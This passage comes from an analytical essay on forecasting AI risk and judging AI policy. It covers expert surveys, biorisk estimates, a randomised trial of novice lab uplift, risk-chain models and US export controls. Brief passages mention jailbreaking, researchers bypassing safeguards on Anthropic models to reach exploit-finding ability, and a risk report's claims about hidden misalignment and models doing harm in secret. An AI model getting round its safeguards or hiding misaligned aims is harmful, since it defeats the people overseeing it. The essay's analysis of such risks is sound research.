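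A forecaster who wants the total risk also needs the probability of each scenario. An earlier LEAP survey asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario as the best match for 2030, which, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out, differs from asking how likely each scenario is. The corrected wording of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* says that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. That could mean a 23 percent chance that everyone agrees progress was rapid, or a certainty that about a quarter of the panel will think so. The critic also objected that even the slow scenario described AI close to human level, although panel members could still choose it as the best match if progress was slower.

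Separate estimates for each pace do let readers substitute their own view of how fast AI will develop. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance and the slow one 80 percent would calculate a risk by 2100 of 3.6 percent from the median expert's answers. Someone who thinks the chances are even would get 6 percent. (Both sets of weights are invented and leave out any scenario in between.)

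### The record of forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have often misjudged the pace. In 2022 the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely they had thought the AI results that actually occurred:

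| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so the error did not come from generally expecting too little of technology.

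More recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too slow as well. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, a higher score than most of the LEAP panel expected. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months typically took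 six to 18 months.

Todd blames the errors in the early forecasts on two mistakes. Todd assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly return to the older, slower trend. Todd also underestimated how quickly a low test score can rise. Going from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as going from 10 to 20.

Short-term forecasts have sometimes been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two tests, including FrontierMath, and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which measures cybersecurity skill. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, so if they had predicted AI's new abilities correctly, they might have overestimated how quickly those abilities would change the wider world.

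Misjudging the pace also distorts the estimated effect of a policy. By the formula in the first section, the compute rule slows progress to about 84 percent of its former pace. This delays a dangerous milestone by about seven months if it is 36 months away without the rule, but by only three and a half months if it is 18 months away. Under the invented assumption that the hazard halves for every 24 months of preparation, the delay multiplier would be 0.90 in the 18-month case instead of 0.82, so a forecaster who expected 36 months would have overestimated the benefit of delay by nearly a factor of two. And if Congress took two years to pass the rule, a milestone 18 months away would arrive before the rule took effect.

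An analyst could reduce this error by projecting the baseline from measured trends and asking a panel only how far the policy would move AI development away from those trends. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of existing trends. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat extrapolation either. The tournament's forecasts were not about the effects of policies, so nobody has tested whether people judge a policy's effect on the trend well.

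Choosing forecasters with the best records might improve estimates of speed, but there is no sign yet that it would improve estimates of the link between speed and risk. Accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' beliefs about long-term risks, so a government could not settle the dispute between experts worried about AI and sceptics by checking whose short-term predictions came true.

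## Misuse estimates and a randomised trial

Forecasters have estimated how particular AI abilities would change the risk of a deadly epidemic, and biologists have tested one assumption behind such estimates in a laboratory. The estimates cover epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. Chin's example of catastrophic harm is several million deaths, so the estimates can't be used directly in a model of catastrophe. They are still the best evidence available on how the links in the misuse channel work.

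### From test scores to epidemics

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. They then estimated the probability again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. One assumption was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

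The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI passed that test. The survey also asked about safeguards, and its questions form a chain from capability to risk to safeguard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises the study, gives answers for four of the six links:

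| Link | Median answer |
|---|---|
| When AI will match the best virology team on the test | After 2030 |
| From that test result to annual risk | 0.3% rises to 1.5% |
| From that test result to what non-experts can do in a laboratory | No estimate |
| From half of non-experts being able to make influenza virus to annual risk | 0.3% rises to 1.25% |
| From safeguards to the number of people who can get dangerous help | No estimate |
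| From safeguards to annual risk, if half of non-experts have that ability | 1.25% falls to 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, and a legal duty on companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The fall to 0.4 percent starts from 1.25 percent, in a scenario about people's skills, while the 1.5 percent figure comes from a separate scenario about a test score. News reports and the study's abstract list the figures as 0.3, 1.5 and 0.4 percent, which makes them look like a single sequence. In the skills scenario, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, and multiply the total risk by 0.32. If they cut the risk by the same proportion in the test-score scenario, they would reduce 1.5 percent to about 0.5 percent. These multipliers may not match any one expert's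 view, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

Each answer about risk also covers several steps at once. An expert who says that a test result would raise the risk fivefold has to judge how much the model would help a novice, how many people would want to misuse it and how often they would succeed. The survey therefore splits the policy question into links, but experts give one overall judgement on each link.

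The institute draws a 95 percent confidence interval around each median, which shows how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, but not how much the experts disagree. A later survey with a very similar question gives an idea of the disagreement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the middle half of 77 answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. A fivefold increase would raise the lower figure to 0.025 percent and the upper one to 5 percent.

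Most respondents expected AI to match the top virologists on the test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model could do so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Forecasters had again underestimated AI's progress on tests, but the result also allows a rough check on the conditional estimate. If the experts' answers described how they would really revise their views, similar people should afterwards have put the risk at around 1.5 percent. In the later survey, conducted in August 2025 or later, the median was still 0.3 percent.

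That comparison has several weaknesses. Superforecasters made up a larger share of the later panel, some respondents may not have heard about the test result, and some AI companies had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime. The institute planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a fairer comparison. For now, there is little sign of the fivefold increase that the first panel said it would make.

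### Testing one link in a laboratory

A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 also provided evidence that had been lacking on how a model's test scores relate to what a novice can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which was run by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks that model the skills needed to reconstruct a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core of that process.

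The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading language models, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models had their safety filters switched off and included o3, which had already matched the virologists on the written test. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with language models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

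The interval is so wide because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the completion rate they observed without models, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36 percent of the time, and a tripling 73 percent of the time.

Less demanding measures gave some signs of a benefit. The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, but this fell just short of statistical significance. The language-model group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range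 from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The results make a large benefit to novices from these models unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

Several things may explain why a model that rivals virologists on written tests helped so little. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Much of the work also depends on manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed the result.

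The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and separated the work into discrete tasks, so it did not test whether anyone could carry out a whole project unaided. It also excluded people with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques, who might benefit more from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

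### What forecasters had expected

During the trial, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the outcome. The respondents were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The last column of the table is the completion rate with language models divided by the rate without them.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models | Ratio |
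|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' medians were closest to the actual completion rates, followed by those of the biosecurity experts and then those of the virologists, who knew most about the work. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of their tests, though superforecasters had the lowest median in more than three quarters of random resamples. Of the 15 people who did best on 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

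The results are much stronger evidence against some of these forecasts than others. If the true completion rate with language models had been 27 percent, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes only about once in a million trials. The 12 percent forecast for the internet group was not clearly wrong, because a true rate of 12 percent would produce five or fewer successes in a group of 76 about one time in eleven. The ratio between the two median forecasts, 2.3, is within the trial's confidence interval.

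A risk model that uses multipliers uses this ratio, not the completion rates. The virologists may have estimated it best. Their ratio was 1.3, close to the 1.4 from the pooled analysis, while the superforecasters' was 2.0. A ratio of two medians only roughly reflects what individuals believed, and 17 virologists is a small group. But the example shows that the best forecasters of a quantity are not necessarily the best forecasters of how much a policy or technology changes it. An analyst who chooses experts by track record should check that the record is for the kind of estimate the model uses.

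The two surveys also contain errors in opposite directions. Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, but they overestimated how much the models would help novices in a laboratory. These errors would partly cancel in a forecast of misuse risk for 2025, so a holistic estimate could look reasonable even though the beliefs behind it were wrong. The estimate would go wrong later if only one of those beliefs were corrected.

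### How much of an error reaches the final estimate

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The estimate from the 15 most accurate forecasters fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. The median forecast of the completion rate had been five times the actual rate, but correcting it lowered the median estimate of risk by only a third.

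The institute also asked what people would conclude from future trials with newer models. If 5 percent of novices succeeded without language models and 25 percent with them, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk would roughly double, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If 50 percent succeeded with language models, the median estimate would be 1.3 percent.

A straight line fits these three answers quite well:

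annual risk in percent = 0.2 + 0.02 × (percentage of novices who succeed with language models)

The line gives risks of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2 percent. It includes about 0.2 percentage points of risk that don't depend on how much the models help novices. That makes sense, because the survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and some people could cause an outbreak without any help from AI. The forecast completion rate of 27 percent implies a risk of 0.74 percent on this line, and the actual rate of 5.2 percent implies 0.30 percent. Overestimating the completion rate about fivefold therefore overstates the risk by a factor of about 2.4.

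As the models improve, the constant part of the risk does less to limit the effect of estimation errors. When the success rate doubles from 25 to 50 percent, the median risk estimate rises from 0.7 to 1.3 percent, a factor of 1.9. By then, most of the risk comes from novices with AI, so an error in estimating their abilities changes the risk estimate almost proportionally. The more the total risk depends on an intermediate variable, the more precisely a forecaster needs to measure it.

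These answers also affect the invented worked example, which assumed that the misuse hazard is proportional to the number of people with access, so cutting access by a fifth gave a multiplier of 0.80. But restricting access can remove only the risk that the models add. If that added risk is proportional to the number of users, the same cut has no effect when the models give novices no advantage. When 25 percent of novices succeed with the models' help, the models add 0.4 points of a total risk of 0.7, and removing a fifth of those 0.4 points gives a multiplier of 0.89. When 50 percent succeed, the multiplier is 0.85. Using 0.80 throughout would overstate the benefit in every case, and most for the weakest models.

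The relation between novices' success and outbreak risk is itself only a belief. Respondents' answers may have been muted because they thought carefully about accidents and trained attackers, or because they were reluctant to move far from their first estimates. The small revision after the real trial has another explanation too. The forecast was for 2028, and respondents expected later models to do better. Their median prediction for the completion rate in a repeat of the trial was 7 percent with 2026 models and 11 percent with 2030 models. Respondents also agreed more closely in the second survey, but people who have just read each other's forecasts would probably converge even if they had learned nothing from the trial.

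### Writing out the chain

Instead of asking directly about outbreak risk, a study can estimate each step that leads to an outbreak. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for lone attackers, using six quantities: the number of people in each of several groups, the share with the necessary skills, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths. In the scenario of most concern, AI gives another 10 percent of science graduates the skills and also helps with planning, which raises the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) gave median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

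The increases are roughly sevenfold and sixfold, similar to the fivefold increase in the direct survey. This similarity is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Righetti helped to run that survey, drew on forecasting data for the model and assumed a different change in AI's abilities. The levels are far less certain than the ratios. Righetti's 90 percent range runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the change and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it.

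In this model too, the risk grows by less than the input does. An elevenfold increase in the number of people with the skills raises the risk only sevenfold, because those who gain the skills are less likely to attempt an attack than specialists who already have them. Experts have long debated whether such calculations suit terrorism, since there are few past attacks to check them against. Many recommend keeping the models simple and presenting them alongside a qualitative discussion.

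*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* turns this approach into a general procedure. An analyst chooses a scenario and describes it with four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. The analyst then uses past cases and statistics to estimate the risk without AI. To estimate how AI changes the risk, the analyst chooses an indicator for each quantity, usually a test that models can take. Experts look at a task from that test and estimate what the quantity would be if that were the hardest task a model could solve. They do this for about five levels of difficulty, so the analyst can update the estimate when a new model appears without consulting them again.

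The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. Each scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. To test the review process, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

An abstract chain with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Ten people each make one attempt a year, and an attempt has to pass three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected number of successes is

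10 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year

which makes the chance of at least one success in a year 9.6 percent. Suppose AI raises the middle probability to 0.4 and attracts five more people. The expected number becomes 15 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the chance of at least one success becomes 26 percent.

The example also shows that estimates need the most care where AI could raise the risk most. Improving the first step can at most double the risk, because that step already succeeds half the time, but there is no such limit on the effect of adding attackers. The methodology's test case doesn't estimate AI's effect on any step with a baseline probability above 85 percent, since the increase could never exceed 18 percent.

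To account for uncertainty, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert gave and multiplies the values together. Suppose an expert thinks that, with AI, 10, 15 and 20 attackers are equally likely, and that middle probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are also equally likely. If the two quantities are independent, the expected number of successes ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 a year and averages 0.30. But more people may try when success is likelier, and the simulations leave this out, a limitation stated in the methodology. If the two quantities rise together, the average is 0.33, and the worst case comes up one time in three instead of one in nine.

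Each run of the simulation uses only one expert's answers, because mixing answers from people who see the danger differently could give a total that none of them believes. Mixing the superforecasters' conditional estimates of extinction could cause the same problem.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected harm. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect for one of the models. They disagreed far more about quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the test tasks got harder, so the simulation's estimates are least certain for the most capable systems.

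To cover the other models, Murray and colleagues had language models play the part of experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts but much lower quantities, with narrower ranges. Relying on the simulated estimates could make the risk look smaller and better understood than human experts think it is. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, and hope that publishing them will let experts see where they disagree.

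The choice of indicator may be a greater weakness. The methodology uses written or computerised tests because they are cheap and work on any model, while a trial with human participants is expensive and soon out of date. But in the Active Site trial, a model that matched top virologists on such a test gave novices no measurable help in completing the core tasks. An analyst who used the test score to estimate what novices could do would have set the multiplier for that step much too high. The methodology's developers recognise that trials provide more comprehensive evidence, and they hope to register predictions for future trials in cybersecurity. Checking those predictions would test individual links in a risk model, even though nobody can test the final probability.

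An analyst should also avoid dividing the chain too finely. Smaller steps are easier to match with a test, but experts estimating a whole stage can allow for routes the analyst never thought of. Experts estimating narrow steps may each imagine a different kind of attack, so that the combined estimates don't correspond to any attack that could really happen.

### Attackers who switch routes

Blocking one step of a chain seems to stop the whole attack, but attackers may find another way through. The methodology represents alternatives with two rules. Under one, attackers can try several routes to the same goal, and the step succeeds if any of them works. If the routes are independent and have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the step's probability is

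1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Under the other rule, attackers have to commit to a single route.

Suppose the middle step in the invented chain succeeds 40 percent of the time with the best AI model, 30 percent with a weaker model that anyone can download, and 20 percent without AI. A policy then makes the best model unavailable to all 15 attackers.

| What attackers can do | Middle step before the policy | Middle step after | Expected successes per year, before and after |
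|---|---|---|---|
| Use the best model or no AI | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30, 0.15 |
| Choose one model, then switch to the weaker one | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30, 0.225 |
| Try both models independently | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.435, 0.225 |

If everyone switches, the policy prevents half as many attacks as it would if nobody could. If a fraction w of attackers switch and the rest go without AI, it prevents 0.15 − 0.075w successful attacks a year. A forecaster therefore also needs to estimate what share of attackers would switch and how well the substitute works. The policy's larger effect in the last row depends on the two models failing for unrelated reasons. If the weaker model works only where the better one would have worked too, trying both is no better than using the better one alone, and the result is the same as in the second row.

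A risk model can't account for attackers switching to a route that its builders overlooked. Engineers often add a small probability, called a leak term, that an attack succeeds by some unlisted means. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* leaves it out for simplicity, so a policy that closed every listed route would appear to remove the risk entirely. Dividing the risk into separate scenarios can cause a similar error. If a policy drives attackers from one kind of target to another, the model of the first scenario will show fewer attackers, but the total risk will be understated unless someone adds them to the model of the second.

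The effect of screening DNA orders depends on whether malicious customers can switch to suppliers that don't screen. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that about 80 percent of commercial suppliers would have to check their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Partial coverage can work as long as outsiders can't tell which suppliers check. If orders were spread evenly, a customer choosing blindly would face a check four times out of five. If the remaining fifth were easy to identify, malicious customers would order from them, and the same 80 percent coverage would achieve much less. The risk therefore doesn't fall linearly as more suppliers screen, and how far it falls depends on what attackers know.

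The median forecast of 0.4 percent with safeguards largely avoids this problem because the survey question let respondents assume that the law required the most capable models to be proprietary, so nobody could download them and remove their protections. Respondents could also assume that all major economies required DNA screening. Few real proposals are that strict. In June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, security experts and former White House officials were still calling for mandatory screening. A forecaster assessing a rule that covers only American developers can't apply the survey's multiplier of 0.32. Experts would first have to estimate how many attackers would switch to foreign or downloadable models, and how capable those models would be when the rule took effect.

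## What enacted policies did to the intermediate variables

The Active Site trial could isolate the effect of language models because it randomly assigned which participants could use them. Governments don't choose at random where a policy applies. Checking a forecast that a rule will slow Chinese developers by six months requires measuring their progress under the rule and estimating what it would have been without the rule. For policies already in force, the first is sometimes possible, but the second is much harder, as US controls on AI chips show.

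### Chips that never enter China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls should leave Chinese developers with less compute, which should slow them and widen the American lead. But The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were still challenging their American rivals after years of controls, because they could develop competitive models at much lower cost.

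Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The New York Times reported that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Trade statistics would record those chips as exports to Malaysia and would miss smuggled chips altogether. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict how many chips China would legally import and still badly overestimate how much compute Chinese developers would lose.

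Chinese developers also used distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. This lets a developer progress with less compute of its own, so even an exact count of the chips it uses would be a poor measure of how fast it is progressing.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips abroad. A week later, The Business Times cited unnamed people familiar with two Chinese developers, Z.AI and Moonshot AI, on the companies' schedules.

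| Reported effect | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Z.AI had not released its next flagship model, which it had planned for November | Observed, though the planned date comes from two unnamed people |
| American companies' safeguards against distillation helped cause the delay | One unnamed person's explanation |
| The chip rule could push the release from the end of 2026 into early 2027 or later | The same person's forecast |
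| Moonshot's interval between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more | A forecast that applies only if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing |
| The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent from its level at the end of October | Observed in a price index, but the cause is uncertain |

Z.AI's technology was probably set back by less than the flagship's delay suggests. In the meantime, the company released a smaller model, which it says can match models three or four times its size because of a new design.

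Moonshot's expectation is more useful to a forecaster because it connects a loss of compute to a loss of speed. In Tadepalli's formula, progress scales with research compute to the power 0.45, so a company with an unchanged research staff would have to lose 79 percent of its research compute before its pace halved. If Moonshot rents about that share abroad, its expectation fits the formula. If it rents only a third, the interval should grow from six months to just over seven. An auditor who knew the share could test the link between compute and speed before any catastrophe occurred.

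The interval between releases is an ambiguous measure of speed, however, because it could double whether Moonshot slows its research or only releases models less often. If research proceeds at half its former pace, the company falls another six months behind where it would have been each year. If research continues as before and only the releases slow, the average age of its newest public model rises from three months to six and then stays there.

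### Why there is no clean comparison

The chip rule came while OpenAI and Anthropic were making their models harder to distill, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both measures as hurting Chinese developers at the same time. If those developers slow down in 2027, their release dates alone won't show which measure caused the slowdown.

An analyst could try comparing developers that depended on overseas chips with developers that didn't. Suppose the average interval between releases grows from six to 12 months in the first group and from six to eight in the second (these numbers are invented). If the distillation crackdown affected both groups equally, the chip rule added four months. But the groups may differ in how much they relied on distillation. Developers that lose their overseas chips may also bid for computing inside China, which would slow the second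 group too and make the rule's effect look smaller than it was.

American developers are no better as a comparison group, because the rule may affect them too. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. If those clients are AI developers, the rule speeds them up by giving them access to chips that Chinese developers would have used.

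The gap between American and Chinese models can also change for reasons unrelated to chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China is six months behind and both countries advance by one unit of capability a month. The American pace then doubles while the Chinese pace stays the same. A year later, China has gained 12 units and reached a level that the United States reached nine months earlier. The lag has grown by three months although nothing has slowed China down, and a forecast that export controls would add three months would appear exactly right.

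The timing of the controls makes the problem worse. The November rule targeted a method that Chinese companies were already using to get around earlier restrictions. If Washington tends to tighten the rules when Chinese developers are doing well, strict controls will often coincide with strong Chinese progress. A simple comparison of years with strict and loose rules will then make the controls look less effective than they are.

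### Nineteen days without two models

A sudden change in access in June 2026 came closer to a natural experiment. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards and reach the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The government feared misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

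The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A forecaster who relied on the text of the order would have underestimated the change in the intermediate variable from the first day.

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 companies and agencies received it that week, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

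These dates are public and precise, but the effect on misuse has only been asserted. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, maintains that comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. If so, attackers could have switched to another model, and in any case they could have waited. Even if the order had stopped all misuse of the two models, it would have done so for only 19 days, about 5 percent of a year. Cody adds that Anthropic agreed to further safeguards before the government lifted the controls. If those safeguards remain in place, they could matter more than the suspension did.

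Catastrophes are too rare for a 19-day comparison, so an analyst would have to look at smaller harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are normally about 20 serious cyberattacks in 19 days. Chance alone would typically move that count by four or five. Attacks would have to fall by nearly half before the change stood out, and a realistic effect would be far smaller. The suspension also took the models away from defenders, and an attacker could still have used a flaw found in May.

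A forecast for any legally doubtful policy also needs a probability that the policy survives. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and that an Anthropic customer was already suing to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies did not review the order and that the official in charge of export controls called such a review unnecessary. Someone who assumed that the order would last a year would have overestimated its duration by a factor of 19.

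### A public indicator for each channel

Forecasters can check their estimates only if someone publishes the relevant quantity before and after a policy takes effect. The most thorough work so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns speed. The indicators for competition, misuse and safety spending are weaker.

| Channel | Best public indicator | Publisher | Main weakness |
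|---|---|---|---|
| Development speed | Growth in a company's capability scores | METR and Anthropic | Covers one company, with a wide margin of error |
| Competition | Months between different developers reaching the same score | Epoch AI publishes scores from which others can calculate it | Leaves out models that companies haven't released |
| Misuse | Each model's terms of access, and reports of blocked attempts | Developers | Doesn't show how many people could obtain a dangerous capability |
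| Safety investment | Share of research compute used for safety | Anthropic | One week's figure, using the company's own definition |

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a combined index of capability tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR's overall estimate was that the speed of improvement had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

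That is too imprecise to check the forecast for the first section's compute rule. That rule would slow progress to about 84 percent of its former pace, which would reduce 1.9 to 1.6. Since 1.6 is still inside METR's interval, an evaluator with eleven weeks of inside access might not be able to tell whether the rule had slowed Anthropic, though a pause would be much easier to detect.

METR also guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the true share is much smaller, the age limit on research models would slow progress less.

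Speed was measured less well earlier in the year. In February, Anthropic's conclusion about how far its models could automate research depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its case. Even after the longer assessment, the two organisations did not fully agree on whether the models had passed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had passed the threshold.

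The competition indicator fluctuates with release dates. If a follower releases a model every six months, its measured lag grows between releases and falls at each new one. Two measurements five months apart could therefore make it look as if a policy had widened the gap by five months when the underlying gap had not changed. An average over several releases would be more reliable, but collecting the data would take years. Distillation causes a different error, because a model trained on a rival's answers may score nearly as well as the rival's model although its developer could not have reached that level alone.

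For misuse, developers announce who may use each model, but the official rules on access are less clear. The US government has not published its framework for reviewing advanced models, so outsiders don't know which models it covers (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Terms of access also provide little information about downloadable models, which developers can't control after publishing them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

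Anthropic has detected and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, according to a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But a count of blocked attempts rises both when more people try and when detection improves. If the count doubled after a new safety law, that could mean the law had failed to deter attackers or that it had improved detection.

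### Safety spending

Safety spending has the weakest indicator of the four. Company accounts don't provide a better one, because American accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development spending but not the share that goes to safety. Anthropic has filed a prospectus with the US financial regulator to prepare for selling shares. OpenAI pledged compute for safety in 2023, but the pledge doesn't show how much it spent.

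California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to disclose what they spend on safety. A forecaster can check from these disclosures whether a company has a procedure for testing its models, but not whether it has doubled its safety research.

A total for safety spending would miss some of the most expensive precautions anyway. Amodei's list of costly choices includes delaying the release of Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China, both of which reduce revenue without appearing in a safety budget. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety after a series of incidents. The companies mainly lost time by doing this, so a forecaster would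 see it in the speed channel, if at all.

### Why the risk was low

Even if all four indicators were excellent and risk fell after a government adopted a policy, someone would still have to work out why it fell. Anthropic's assessment of its models shows how difficult that is. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument into eight claims, including that the models probably can't do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the company set out this argument more formally than its assessments of automated research and of biological and chemical weapons.

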